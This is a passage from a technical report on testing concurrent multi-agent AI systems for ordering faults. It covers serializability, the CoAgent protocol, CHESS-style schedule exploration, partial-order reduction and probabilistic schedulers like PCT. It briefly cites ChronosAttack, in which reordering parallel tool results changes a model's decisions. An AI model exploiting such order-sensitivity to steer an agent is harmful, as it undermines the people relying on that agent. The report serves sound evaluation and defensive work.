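- If a task reads an object and another task later changes it, the reader comes first.

A run is conflict-serializable if the graph has no cycle. Any order that follows the arrows is then a matching serial order.

In the canary run, B read geo's image before A changed it, so B must come before A. But A listed the deployments before B added one, so A must come before B. These constraints form a cycle, so no serial order satisfies both. The lost update has the same form, since each agent reads the list before the other overwrites it. In Khan's *S-Bus* (2026), four agents writing to one shared key silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

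The graph can reject harmless runs. Suppose two agents each list a folder's contents and then save a report there, each under a different name. Each agent read the folder before the other changed it, so the graph has a cycle, but the folder ends up with both reports, as it would in either serial order.

The graph can also miss a fault if the record is incomplete. If the record omits B's read of geo's image, for instance, the canary graph has one arrow and no cycle. Incomplete records are a practical problem with agents, which read widely, often through general-purpose commands. *CoAgent* reports that the S-Bus system could not detect 74% of the reads in a set of coding tasks.

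### Locking and optimistic validation

Databases enforce conflict serializability in two main ways. With two-phase locking, tasks can share a lock for reading, but a lock for writing excludes all other tasks, and each task holds its locks until it finishes. Optimistic validation, like snapshot isolation, uses no locks. Each task keeps its writes in a private buffer, and the system publishes them only if no other task has changed anything that task read. Otherwise, the task starts again.

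Both methods suit database tasks that last milliseconds, but an agent may hold a lock for minutes while its model generates text, and a restart discards all the model calls made so far. Agents also tend to read far more than they need, such as a whole code repository, which makes conflicts more likely. Optimistic validation has another problem on live systems, because a Kubernetes cluster has no private buffer in which an agent can create a deployment and observe how it behaves.

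Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried putting locks on the file its agents used to claim tasks. The agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Cursor later added that the agents didn't understand what holding a lock meant and that more prompting didn't help. Optimistic concurrency control reduced the overhead but left the agents confused about their work. Some of these failures occurred because the agents had to manage the locks themselves. Software that takes and releases locks automatically prevents agents from forgetting to release them, but the agents still have to wait.

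### Notifying an agent so that it can repair its work

CoAgent relies on the language model to judge whether a change matters and repair only the affected work, which an ordinary database program cannot do. Its protocol has four rules.

1. CoAgent gives each agent a rank at launch. The ranks define the serial order that the run has to match.
2. When an agent reads an object, it receives the value left by its own writes and those of earlier-ranked agents. CoAgent hides the writes of later-ranked agents.
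3. Writes take effect immediately. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later-ranked agent, which decides whether its plan is affected and repairs what it needs to.
4. If two writes to the same object arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes and reapplies them in rank order, without consulting a model. Each tool prepares an undo script before it writes.

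In the canary test, A ranked before B. The canary doesn't exist in that serial order until A has finished, so A was right to leave it out. Only B's reading of geo's image was wrong. When A repaired geo, CoAgent notified B, which read the image again and corrected the canary. The repair was complete 6.4 seconds after A's write.

The ranks also stop agents from correcting each other forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8, and one agent must set x to half of y while the other must set y to half of x. If both act at once and each then responds to the other's change, the values fall to 4, 2, 1 and so on. With ranks, the earlier agent sets x to 4 and ignores later changes to y. The other agent may first set y to 4, but once notified that x has changed, it sets y to 2 and stops. Running the first agent and then the second gives the same result.

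The canary test had the following results.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Final image on the canary | What happened to B's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 | good | B kept all of it |
| No coordination | 31.8 | bad | B kept all of it, including the mistake |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 | good | The agents blocked each other, and B had to start again |
| Optimistic validation | 63.7 | good | B discarded about 32 seconds of work |
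| CoAgent | 32.8 | good | B changed only the image |

### Ten workloads and three assumptions

*CoAgent* compares these methods on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials per pair. The first task in each pair came from either WorkBench (a simulated office) or AIOpsLab (a set of server faults from Microsoft Research). The researchers wrote the second task so that the pair would show a known kind of concurrency fault.

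Without coordination, only 13% of trials passed. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as serial execution, but it used 1.15 times as many tokens and its pass rate was about five percentage points lower. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast as serial execution and averaged 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Optimistic validation ran at 0.93 times the serial speed and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

Because the researchers chose the pairs to conflict, the 13% does not estimate how often ordinary agents would succeed. The trials also covered only the orders that happened to occur on one machine, so this part of the evidence meets the sampled criterion at most. For orders that did not occur, *CoAgent* offers a proof, which rests on three assumptions about the agents:

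- An agent that runs alone from a suitable starting state completes its task.
- An agent acts only through tools that declare everything they read and write, and it takes in each notification before its next action.
- An agent that receives a notification judges correctly whether the change affects its plan, and repairs exactly the actions that depended on the old value.

The last assumption failed in 5 trials, in which the model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, misjudged whether a notification was relevant. With only 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 2% to 11%, and the rate could differ for another mix of tasks. CoAgent's ranks deal with the order of events, but an evaluator still has to measure how often the model makes a bad repair.

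The assumption about tools can also depend on a model's judgement. Nobody can list in advance everything an unrestricted command line will read or write, so CoAgent has a separate agent build restricted tools on request and declare what each one reads and writes. If that agent overlooks some data a tool reads, CoAgent cannot identify which agents to notify when that data changes.

### How many multi-agent failures come from concurrency?

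The canary run shows that concurrency can cause a failure even when each agent does its own task properly. *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, claims more broadly that many failures blamed on poor communication or coordination are concurrency failures. It cites studies in which multi-agent systems failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time. If the claim is right, developers should put more effort into isolation and conflict detection, and better prompts or models will help less than they expect. The paper limits its argument to agents that share data they can change.

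The strongest evidence for this comparison comes from *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026), which tested a single coding agent against two versions of a team led by a manager. In one version, the agents shared a workspace and the manager told them to stay out of each other's files. In the other, each agent had its own copy of the code and merged its changes after testing them.

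| Benchmark | Single agent | Team, shared workspace | Team, separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Commit0-Lite (writing Python libraries) | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

Separate copies raised the team's score by 7.8 points on PaperBench and 3.0 on Commit0-Lite. This suggests that interference was lowering the teams' scores, especially on PaperBench, where teams sharing a workspace scored below the single agent. But Geng and Neubig compared final scores, not counts of conflicts, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from preventing conflicts and how much from combining work in a more orderly way.

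*Position* also attributes 67.1% of the failures in a benchmark called Silo-Bench to concurrency. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent part of a dataset and required all the agents to agree on an answer, such as the largest number. The paper classified 301 runs. In 37.2% of them, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others, and in 29.9%, agents submitted different answers. The 67.1% is the sum of these two figures.

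The sum is wrong because 67 runs belong to both groups, and because the percentages refer to all runs, including 153 successes. The two groups contain 135 different runs, or 45% of the total. If none of the successful runs received a failure label, those 135 runs make up 91% of the failures, so correcting the arithmetic could strengthen the claim.

The larger problem is that *Position* blames early submissions on missing barriers, even though Silo-Bench already runs in synchronised rounds, and every message sent in one round becomes visible at the start of the next. One agent that submitted after contacting only 28 of 100 agents could have waited for more rounds, so this looks like a poor decision about when to stop. A rule against answering before all the data had arrived might have prevented the mistake, but that doesn't mean an unlucky order of events caused it. Liu and colleagues, three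 of whom also wrote *Position*, blame the way agents reason when combining information.

The paper's other figures are also weak evidence about causes. It attributes "inter-agent misalignment", which accounts for 36.9% of failures in the MAST traces, to stale reads and inconsistent data. That category includes more than conflicts over shared data, and few of the related MAST-Data runs that Khan checked had agents reading and then changing shared data. The paper also reports that a system called MegaAgent took 800 seconds with parallel scheduling and 4,505 seconds without it, but this comparison does not measure errors.

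An evaluator could use the serial standard for a better test by repeating the tasks from failed concurrent runs one at a time, from the same starting state and several times in each order. If the failures mostly disappear, concurrency is the likely cause, but if they persist, the agents probably can't do the tasks even without concurrency. The single-agent comparison in Silo-Bench doesn't distinguish these causes, because the single agent receives all the data at once. *Position* acknowledges that current benchmarks can't separate the two kinds of failure and leaves more rigorous testing to later work.

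### When a serial order is unsafe

Matching a serial order guarantees that a concurrent run is safe only if that order is safe. Suppose one agent audits vendors and revokes the approval of any with forged bank details, while another pays all approved vendors. A vendor with forged details gets paid if the paying agent runs first, but not if the auditing agent does. Both orders are serial, so a serializability check passes either result. *Always-On Agents* calls for equivalence to "some safe serial order", but checking that an order is safe requires the written safety rule that the comparison was meant to replace.

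Where such a rule exists, serializability can still save a lot of work. Three agents with ten steps each can interleave in trillions of ways but have only six serial orders. If every concurrent run is serializable and all six serial orders end in a safe state, every interleaving ends in a safe state too. The evaluator still has to run each serial order many times.

This shortcut doesn't work for rules about what happens during a run. In the invoice order C-R-P (check, revoke, pay), the agent reads the approval before the colleague changes it, so the graph has an arrow from the agent to the colleague. There is no arrow back, because the payment doesn't read the approval. The run therefore counts as serializable despite the forbidden payment, with "pay, then revoke" as the matching order. Even strict serializability, which also preserves the real-time order of tasks that don't overlap, allows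 this run, because the revocation happened during the agent's task.

Now suppose the payment service reads the approval again and refuses to pay. The agent's task has then read the approval both before and after the revocation, which creates a cycle in the precedence graph. The precedence-graph test therefore rejects this run, which prevented the forbidden payment, even though it accepts the run that made the payment. Comparing final states avoids the false rejection, because R-C-P also leaves the invoice unpaid and the vendor revoked, but it still accepts the run with the forbidden payment.

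CoAgent's guarantee also applies only after all the agents have finished and dealt with their notifications. The canary had the bad image until B repaired it. This was harmless because the canary was running no copies. If it had been taking live traffic, customers would have reached the bad version before the repair.

Some actions, such as sending an email or making a final payment, cannot be repaired. CoAgent therefore waits to run a tool that takes such an action until every earlier-ranked agent has finished, which loses some of the speed of running agents in parallel. This protects a payment from late changes by those agents, but not from the colleague in purchasing, who has no rank and can revoke the approval without using CoAgent's tools.

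## Exploring orders systematically

An evaluator who applies the every-order criterion has to search for dangerous orders deliberately, because chance may not produce them. Testers of ordinary concurrent software faced this problem first and built tools that force a program through one order after another. The tools are based on the assumptions that swapping two unrelated steps doesn't change the outcome and that the same order always gives the same outcome. Both assumptions can fail when a language model reads the steps' results.

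### Taking over the scheduler

An ordinary program can do several things at once by running threads, which are separate sequences of steps that share memory. The operating system normally chooses which thread runs next. *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* (Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2008) describes CHESS, a Microsoft tool that makes this choice itself, without any change to the operating system. It uses a thin layer of wrappers to intercept the program's calls to the concurrency interface, the set of functions for requesting things like locks and timers. The Windows interface needed 134 wrappers and about 2,500 lines of code.

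CHESS runs the same test repeatedly, in a different order each time. Each run has three phases.

1. **Replay.** CHESS repeats a saved list of scheduling choices. In the first run the list is empty.
2. **Record.** CHESS lets each thread run until it finishes, has to wait or gives way to another. It saves each choice, along with the other threads that could have run at that point.
3. **Search.** After the test ends, CHESS picks an alternative that it hasn't tried and builds the next schedule from it.

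If a run fails, its schedule is already on disk, so a developer can replay the failure at will.

One test of CCR, a Microsoft library for asynchronous programs, failed once after many months of passing. When Musuvathi and colleagues reran it under the normal scheduler, it always passed. CHESS found the fault in just over twenty seconds, after running 6,737 interleavings. In the failing order, worker A registers to process a group of tasks but pauses before receiving them. Worker B starts to cancel the tasks and pauses after the first. The code has not recorded that a cancellation is under way, so A processes the tasks anyway, and the program deadlocks.

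CHESS found 27 faults in eight Microsoft systems. Of these, 25 were previously unknown, and 21 had never appeared in months of stress testing, in which testers run a program under heavy load, hoping to hit an order that causes a fault.

The natural place for an agent's wrappers is the harness, because every tool call and result already passes through it. The evaluator also needs to control outside events, such as the colleague's revocation. The test bench would hold back each tool effect, result and outside event until its turn.

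CHESS ignores real time, so a timer can go off immediately, whatever delay the program requested. A similar testing program for agents could make a 30-second timeout expire before a tool call that normally takes one second finishes. This may produce orders that cannot occur in deployment, so the evaluator would have to check whether the order behind each reported failure can occur in the real system.

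### Starting with few interruptions

Two threads with 100 steps each can interleave in about 10⁵⁹ ways, according to *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (Bindal, Bansal and Lal, 2012). CHESS therefore starts with the orders that contain the fewest preemptions, which are switches away from a thread that could have continued. For n threads with k steps each, the number of orders with c preemptions grows roughly as (nk)ᶜ, far more slowly than the total number of orders. The paper cites experiments on real applications in which two preemptions were enough to expose every known fault.

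If three agents take ten steps each, those steps can happen in about 5.55 trillion orders. Only six of these orders have no preemptions, 162 have one and 3,132 have two, so an evaluator could try every order with at most two preemptions in 3,300 runs.

Many of the faults described so far need no more than that. In C-R-P (check, revoke, pay), the colleague interrupts the agent once. The canary with the wrong image also needs one preemption, between the first agent's listing and its repairs. The AWS failure needs two, one in the delayed Enactor and one in the other Enactor's clean-up.

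Preemption bounding is a good way to find faults early, but an agent that passes this way hasn't met the every-order criterion, because a fault may need more preemptions than the bound allows. Counting preemptions also gives little guidance when a model reads several parallel results. In *ChronosAttack*, the number of swapped reports didn't reliably predict the model's choice.

### Grouping equivalent orders

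Partial-order reduction saves runs without giving up coverage. It relies on the fact that many orders differ only in the position of steps that have nothing to do with each other. Flanagan and Godefroid (2005), in *Dynamic Partial-Order Reduction for Model Checking Software*, call two steps independent if they meet two conditions in every state:

- Neither step makes the other possible or impossible.
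- If both are possible, doing them in either order leads to the same state. In other words, they commute.

Two reads of the same record are independent, and so are two writes to different records. Two operations on the same record conflict if at least one of them is a write.

Two orders are equivalent if one or more swaps of neighbouring independent steps turn one into the other. Equivalent orders form a class, and a tool needs to run only one order from each class. *Counting and Sampling Traces in Regular Languages* (2025) describes this as arguably the most common notion of equivalence in concurrency testing.

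Suppose each of the three agents spends nine of its ten steps on its own files and one step writing to a shared plan. Only the order of the three writes matters, so the 5.55 trillion orders fall into 3! = 6 classes. If each agent wrote to the plan twice, there would be 6!/(2! × 2! × 2!) = 90 classes.

A tool can recognise a class by its happens-before graph. The nodes are the steps of a run, and an arrow points from an earlier step to a later one if both belong to the same thread, or if both use the same resource and at least one changes it. Two runs with the same graph belong to the same class. CHESS stores the graphs of states it has visited to avoid exploring those states again.

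The person writing a wrapper for CHESS has to mark whether an operation changes its resource. If they are unsure, they can mark it as a change, which reduces efficiency somewhat but causes no errors. An evaluator could likewise treat an agent's unrestricted shell commands as conflicting with everything, which would be safe but would leave many more classes to run.

### Finding which steps to reverse

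To work out the classes in advance, a tool would have to predict what every thread will read and write. That is hard for ordinary programs and even harder for agents, whose tool calls depend on what the model generates. Flanagan and Godefroid's method, dynamic partial-order reduction, instead runs the program once and checks which steps conflicted. It then goes back to just before a conflict and tries the two steps in the opposite order.

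In one of their examples, process 1 sets x to 1 and then to 2, while process 2 sets y to 1 and then x to 3.

| Run | Order | Conflict to reverse next | Final x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x=1, x=2, y=1, x=3 | x=2 came before x=3 | 3 |
| 2 | x=1, y=1, x=3, x=2 | x=1 came before x=3 | 2 |
| 3 | y=1, x=3, x=1, x=2 | none | 2 |

These three runs cover all six possible orders. The step y=1 doesn't conflict with any step in the other process, so the method never adds a run just to move it.

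Observing conflicts during execution can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In one benchmark, several threads inserted entries into a shared table. A method that analysed the code in advance had to assume that any two insertions might collide. The dynamic method needed only one run with up to 11 threads, because no collisions occurred.

The original algorithm can start a redundant run and abandon it partway. In *Optimal Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (2014), Abdulla, Aronis and colleagues give an example with one process that writes x and two that read it. The three operations have six orders but only four classes, because swapping adjacent reads changes nothing. If the writer goes first in the first run, the older approach starts at least five runs, while theirs starts exactly four. Their full algorithm also stores the opening steps of each run it still has to make, which guarantees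 one run per class and no abandoned runs. This would be especially useful for agents, because even an abandoned run uses model calls.

### A class can hide the unsafe order

The invoice case shows that the safety rule has to be part of the test. The revocation (R) changes the vendor's approval, and the payment (P) adds an entry to the ledger. They touch different records, and the final state is the same in either order. A tool that checks only these records would put C-P-R and C-R-P in the same class, and it might run only the safe one.

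Flanagan and Godefroid's guarantee covers violations that the program can detect while it runs, such as failed assertions. The evaluator can therefore add an assertion to the payment step that reads the current approval and reports a failure if it has been revoked. Because the payment step then reads a record that the revocation changes, the two steps conflict and the tool tries both orders. The assertion doesn't stop the payment or give the agent any information.

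### Reads that commute in the database but not in the prompt

Suppose the invoice agent requests the vendor's approval (C) and a price list (L) at the same time. Both calls only read, so they commute in the database. But if the harness appends each result to the prompt when its call completes, the model gets a different prompt in each order, so the deliveries don't commute.

*Agentic Interpretation* (2026) describes a similar loss in program analysis. In a classical analysis, the order in which the software processes parts of a program affects only how fast the analysis runs. When a language model makes the judgments, the order can also affect the result, because the model's response may depend on the context it has at the time.

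The 24 possible orders of four independent reads therefore form one class in the database, but 24 classes in a prompt that lists the reads in completion order. Merging those 24 classes would be justified if the model behaved the same way in all of them, but *ChronosAttack* tested four models in all 24 orders, and none of them did.

The number of classes depends on what each model's prompt contains. In the example with the shared plan, each agent takes its own steps one at a time, and its prompt contains only its own results. There are still six classes, because no prompt shows how an agent's private steps interleave with the others'. If the harness instead posts every step to a conversation that all three agents read, each of the 5.55 trillion orders produces a different text and forms its own class.

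Timestamps and sequential IDs in tool results can also reveal the order. *SchedCheck* (2026), which tests how script order affects event-driven block programs, handles this with a simulated clock and a separate seeded counter for IDs. A test bench for agents would need similar controls.

Recorded tool responses can cause a different error. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a test that returns recorded responses in a fixed order. If the agent swaps two independent reads, each call gets the other's response, and the test fails for a reason unrelated to the agent's behaviour. Matching responses to each call's parameters avoids this.

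### What a barrier restores

With a barrier and a fixed presentation order, the prompt is the same whichever read finishes first, so C and L commute again. Suppose the agent reads both results and then reaches its payment step (P), while the colleague may revoke the approval (R) at any time. The eight possible orders fall into three classes.

| When the revocation happens | Orders in the class | What the prompt shows | Result for a careful agent |
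|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | R-C-L-P, R-L-C-P, L-R-C-P | revoked | safe, payment withheld |
| Between check and payment | C-R-L-P, C-L-R-P, L-C-R-P | approved | unsafe |
| After the payment | C-L-P-R, L-C-P-R | approved | safe |

With the barrier, there are three classes and two different prompts. Without it, each class splits in two according to whether C or L finished first, which makes six classes and four different prompts.

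The barrier can't merge the last two classes or prevent C-R-P. A revocation that arrives after the barrier isn't in the prompt but still determines whether the payment is allowed. The evaluator therefore still has to explore the orders of outside events that arrive after the barrier, and of earlier ones that change what a tool reads.

Other details of the presentation can matter even when the order is fixed. With Ren and colleagues' method, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 67.2% of the time when it read all of a subquestion's documents in one request, and 90.5% when it read them one at a time and took notes. GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better with a single request (89.5% against 87.3%). An evaluator therefore has to match every detail of how the deployed agent receives its input, not only the order.

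### The same order can end differently

Abdulla and colleagues assume that each process runs a deterministic program, so the sequence of steps determines the final state and one run per class is enough. But an agent that samples its output may pay in one run and withhold payment in the next, even if nothing else has changed.

If a program departs from the saved schedule during a replay, CHESS tries the replay once more. If that fails too, it continues from wherever the program has ended up and may miss some orders. *SchedCheck* is stricter. It runs the first order twice and marks a program as untrusted unless the two full traces match exactly. An agent whose model samples its outputs would usually fail this check.

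One possible solution is to treat each model output as another branch to explore. Flanagan and Godefroid say their method is compatible with nondeterministic operations. But a model can produce far too many texts for a tool to try, and the test would again fail agents for outputs that will almost certainly never occur.

An evaluator could instead fix the model's answers, as *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* does by setting random seeds. For an agent, the test bench could save the model's first answer to each prompt in a table and reuse it whenever that prompt recurs. With a fixed table, the agent behaves like a deterministic program, so the reduction works. The evaluator then repeats the search with new tables to account for the model's randomness.

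This gives two measures of failure. In the earlier example, an agent picks one of ten approved vendors at random, and one vendor then loses its approval before the payment. If the order, and so the revoked vendor, is fixed in advance, the agent pays that vendor in about 10% of the tables. But 100% of the tables have at least one failing order, the one that revokes whichever vendor the agent picked. The 100% figure is an upper limit on how often a scheduler that reacts to the agent could make it fail.

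In the same example, ordinary partial-order reduction can give the wrong worst-case probability. The agent's pick and the colleague's revocation touch different data, so they commute. A tool may therefore keep only the orders in which the revocation comes first, and calculate a failure probability of 1/10. But if the pick comes first, a reactive scheduler can revoke the chosen vendor, which raises the probability to 1.

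Reductions for systems with random choices need their own conditions. *Confluence Reduction for Probabilistic Systems (extended version)* (2010) introduces three such conditions and detects them by proving logical formulas about a formal description of the system. Nobody has a comparable description of how a language model responds to its prompt, so an evaluator could apply this method directly only to the software around the model.

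### What repeated runs cost

Suppose an agent reads four results in the order they finish, each run takes two minutes and costs ten cents, and every run is safe. The last column gives limits at the 95% confidence level.

| Test | Runs | Cost | Time, one run after another | Upper limit on the failure rate in each order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 orders, 1 run each | 24 | $2.40 | 48 minutes | 95% |
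| 24 orders, 30 runs each | 720 | $72 | 24 hours | about 10% |
| 24 orders, 300 runs each | 7,200 | $720 | 10 days | about 1% |
| Barrier and fixed order, 300 runs | 300 | $30 | 10 hours | about 1% |

The last row assumes that the tools only read and that no outside event interferes. Under those assumptions, the barrier puts all 24 orders in one class. Running many tests in parallel takes less time but doesn't reduce the total cost.

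Thirty runs per order are enough to find frequent failures. If an order fails 10% of the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 runs will fail, but that chance drops to 26% if the order fails 1% of the time. An evaluator can save money by first trying every order a few times, fixing the failures, and paying for 300 runs per order only once the failures have stopped.

The cost grows quickly for longer tasks. CHESS ran 6,737 interleavings of the CCR test in about twenty seconds. The same number of agent runs, one after another, would take more than nine days and cost about $670. With 300 runs per order, about two million runs would cost about $200,000.

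Some of these runs can share model calls. In the barrier example, the model gets the same prompt whether the revocation comes just before or just after the payment. An evaluator can record 300 answers to that prompt and reuse them in both classes, so the three classes need 600 answers instead of 900. The payment service still has to run in every class, because the evaluator is also testing how it responds to the revocation.

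### Exploration so far leaves out the model or the tools

No tool yet appears to do for live agents what CHESS does for threads. The closest work either explores event orders without a language model or runs a language model on recorded results.

*RECEIPT* (2026) comes close for the software around the model. It represents the sender, the observer, the agent and the program as a set of possible steps, and two checkers explore every interleaving, including those where the program exits between any two steps. The system violates five of the seven required properties without the protocol's rules and none with them. The checkers also confirm that the protocol still allows useful actions, such as replying to a running program, so it isn't safe merely because nothing happens. Further tests with real processes but no language model reproduced four forbidden orders when the matching rule was missing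 and passed when it was present.

Khan explored small models of agents that share data. The largest complete search covered 9.3 million states in 38 seconds, with two agents, one shared value and at most three operations. Searches with three agents and six or nine operations didn't finish in ten minutes, though each covered more than 150 million states. They found no violation, but the states they didn't reach could still contain one.

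*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) controls timing on a running service. It replays fixed tool calls from AgentDojo and delays writes by 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds, again without running a model. This shows how a late write can affect a score, but not how an agent would respond to it.

The *ChronosAttack* experiments used live models but replaced real tools with recorded results. They also used no reduction, so the same method would be impractical for ten results.

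The platform behind Gaia2 could provide part of the missing scheduler. Froger and colleagues describe a queue in which an event can run only after every event it depends on has finished. At present, the scenario determines when each event happens. An explorer could instead list the events that are ready, choose one and return later to try the others. It would also need to control when the agent's own tool calls take effect and record what each one reads and writes.

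*REINS* (2026) uses a language model agent to guide the thread scheduling of ordinary programs, in the hope that the agent's understanding of the code will help find faults sooner. Since the program under test is still conventional software, this doesn't solve the problem of testing an agent whose own decisions vary.

### Enumerating workflows is a different task

The word "enumeration" has a different meaning in some agent testing. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) presents SafeAudit, a coverage audit in which a language model lists sequences of tool calls that a user's request might trigger, considers how each could go wrong, and writes test cases with different users and instructions. In the main experiments, each method generated 500 test cases.

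Chen and colleagues turned an existing benchmark's unsafe cases into short safety rules and added them to the agent's instructions one by one to find out what the benchmark had missed. They counted the new cases in which the agent still behaved unsafely. Across three benchmarks and twelve environments, more than 20% of unsafe behaviours were still not covered. Another language model judged safety. Chen and colleagues don't claim to have covered every unsafe case.

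A SafeAudit test case consists of a user's instruction, a state of the environment and a sequence of tool calls. It can reveal that an agent pays without checking, or reuses an outdated account number from an earlier step. But it doesn't specify when outside events happen. "Check the vendor, then pay" counts as one workflow whether the colleague revokes the approval before, between or after the two calls. A test suite could therefore cover every workflow and still miss C-R-P. The graph checker by Xavier and colleagues has the same gap.

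The two methods can work together, with an enumerator choosing the workflows and a schedule explorer varying the order of events within each. With 500 workflows, three classes per workflow and 300 runs per class, this would take 450,000 runs and cost $45,000 at ten cents a run.

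## Testing orders at random with a known chance of finding a fault

Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical for an agent, while ordinary repeated runs give little evidence about orders that the test machine rarely produces. A scheduler can instead draw orders at random in a way that guarantees a minimum chance per run of triggering a fault, even if the evaluator doesn't know which order is dangerous. The guaranteed chance depends on how many ordering constraints must be met for the fault to occur.

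### Bug depth

Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, define the depth of a concurrency fault as the smallest number of ordering constraints sufficient to trigger it. Each constraint requires one event to come before another, and all other events can happen in any order.

The invoice fault has depth 2, because the check (C) must come before the revocation (R), and the revocation before the payment (P). An agent that pays without checking has a fault of depth 1, since a revocation before the payment is enough to trigger it. Several faults from earlier sections also have low depth.

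| Fault | Constraints that trigger it | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Customers reach a missing database | The service opens to traffic before the database exists | 1 |
| Lost update | Each agent reads the list before the other saves it | 2 |
| Canary with the wrong image | B reads geo's image before A repairs it, and A lists the deployments before B creates the canary | 2 |
| AWS failure | The delayed Enactor checks before the newer plan takes effect, applies its old plan after that, and does so before the clean-up deletes the old plan | 3 |

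A condition in the code can add a constraint. In one of Burckhardt and colleagues' examples, one thread sets a "ready" flag before creating an object, and a second thread uses the object if the flag is set. The program fails only if the first thread sets the flag before the second reads it, and the second uses the object before the first creates it, so the depth is 2.

Burckhardt and colleagues expect many real faults to be shallow. The known faults in their six main test programs all had depth 1 or 2, but earlier tools had already found most of them, and shallow faults are easier to find. Nobody appears to have made a similar count for agents.

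### Random priorities with a few random changes

Probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT) needs the maximum number of threads n, the maximum number of steps k and the depth d to search for. Each run works as follows.

1. The scheduler gives the threads random starting priorities and reserves d − 1 lower priorities for later.
2. It draws d − 1 change points at random from the step numbers 1 to k.
3. It always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something. When the run reaches a change point, the thread that has just taken a step drops to one of the reserved priorities.

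If the program has a fault of depth d, each run triggers it with probability at least

1 / (n · kᵈ⁻¹)

In the invoice case, the agent is one thread (C, then P) and the colleague is the other (R). With n = 2, k = 3 and d = 2, there is one change point and there are six equally likely draws.

| Higher starting priority | Change after step 1 | Change after step 2 | Change after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
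| Agent | C-R-P | C-P-R | C-P-R |
| Colleague | R-C-P | R-C-P | R-C-P |

Each run has a one-in-six chance of producing the unsafe order, which equals the guaranteed minimum. The chance that thirty runs all miss it is (5/6)³⁰, or about 0.4%.

A scheduler that flips a coin at every step does better here, because it picks the agent and then the colleague with probability 1/4. But if the agent takes twenty other steps before the check, the scheduler must pick the agent 21 times in a row and then the colleague, and the probability falls to 1/2²², or about 1 in 4.2 million. PCT still needs only a higher starting priority for the agent and a change point right after the check. With 23 steps in total, the probability is 1/2 × 1/23 = 1/46.

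For a 95% chance of triggering the fault at least once, an evaluator would need 137 runs with PCT and about 12.6 million with coin flips. At ten cents a run, the PCT runs would cost $13.70 and the coin-flip runs about $1.26 million.

### Why the guarantee holds

Each constraint makes one event wait for another. In the invoice case, R waits for C, and P waits for R.

The first event that has to wait will do so if its thread has the lowest starting priority, which happens with probability 1/n. A priority just below that of the thread it waits for may not be enough, because that thread could itself be waiting for a lock held by a third thread with an even lower priority, and the first event would then happen too early. Each later event that has to wait needs a change point immediately before it, and each of the d − 1 change points falls in the right place with probability 1/k. The draws are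 independent, so the probabilities multiply.

To prove this, Burckhardt and colleagues imagine a second scheduler that is given the constraints. It uses the same random draws as the real scheduler and stops at the first draw that doesn't match what it needs. It completes a run with probability at least 1/(n · kᵈ⁻¹). Every completed run triggers the fault and follows the same order as the real scheduler's run, so the real scheduler triggers the fault with at least that probability.

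The actual chance is higher if several draws lead to the fault. If the invoice agent makes five unrelated calls between checking and paying, the change point can fall after the check or after any of those calls. PCT then finds the fault with probability 3/8, compared with the guaranteed minimum of 1/16.

An evaluator can also raise the minimum by counting only the steps through which threads can affect each other. Burckhardt and colleagues' tool also leaves out stretches where only one thread can run and counts the steps of each phase of a program separately. For one program, a work queue, these two further measures reduced k from 1,488 to 75. Bindal and colleagues restrict the change points further, to steps that use a few randomly chosen variables. If the invoice agent's twenty earlier steps involve only its own files, the evaluator can leave them out, and the minimum rises from 1/46 back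 to 1/6.

### PCT in practice

Burckhardt and colleagues ran each of six programs a million times with PCT. They compared PCT with stress testing and with a method that inserts random delays. The table shows how often a run triggered the known fault in four of the programs.

| Program | Guaranteed minimum | PCT | Random delays | Stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes (a simulation) | 50% | 49.2% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
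| PBZIP2 (file compression) | 0.01% | 70.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Work queue | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Dryad (data processing) | 0.002% | 16.4% | 0% | 0% |

PCT fell slightly short of the minimum for Barnes because the tool doesn't follow the algorithm exactly. It occasionally lowers the priority of a thread that seems stuck, because a high-priority thread that keeps checking whether a low-priority one has finished would otherwise run forever.

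PCT found the queue fault on its 6th run, while CHESS, the systematic explorer, needed about 200 runs. At a detection rate of 0.2% per run, however, PCT would find the fault within six runs only about 1% of the time, so the early find was probably luck.

### Partial-order sampling and later comparisons

PCT can waste runs on orders that differ only in the position of unrelated steps. *Partial Order Aware Concurrency Sampling* (Yuan, Yang and Gu, 2018) presents POS, which gives every event its own random priority. The scheduler always runs the highest-priority event that is ready, then draws new priorities for the events that compete with it for the same data.

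In the invoice case, the new draws raise the probability of the unsafe order from 1/6 to 1/4. Without them, the unsafe order requires C to have the highest priority, R the next and P the lowest. With them, R gets a new priority after the check, so the probability is 1/2 × 1/2. Twenty earlier steps would reduce this probability to 1/44 if each counted as an event, about the same as PCT's 1/46.

Yuan and colleagues give a ten-statement example program that fails in only one order. POS finds that order with probability 1/48, a random walk (which picks a ready thread at random at every step) with 1/128, and PCT with 1/200. On a collection of programs with known faults, POS found errors 2.6 times as fast as the other two.

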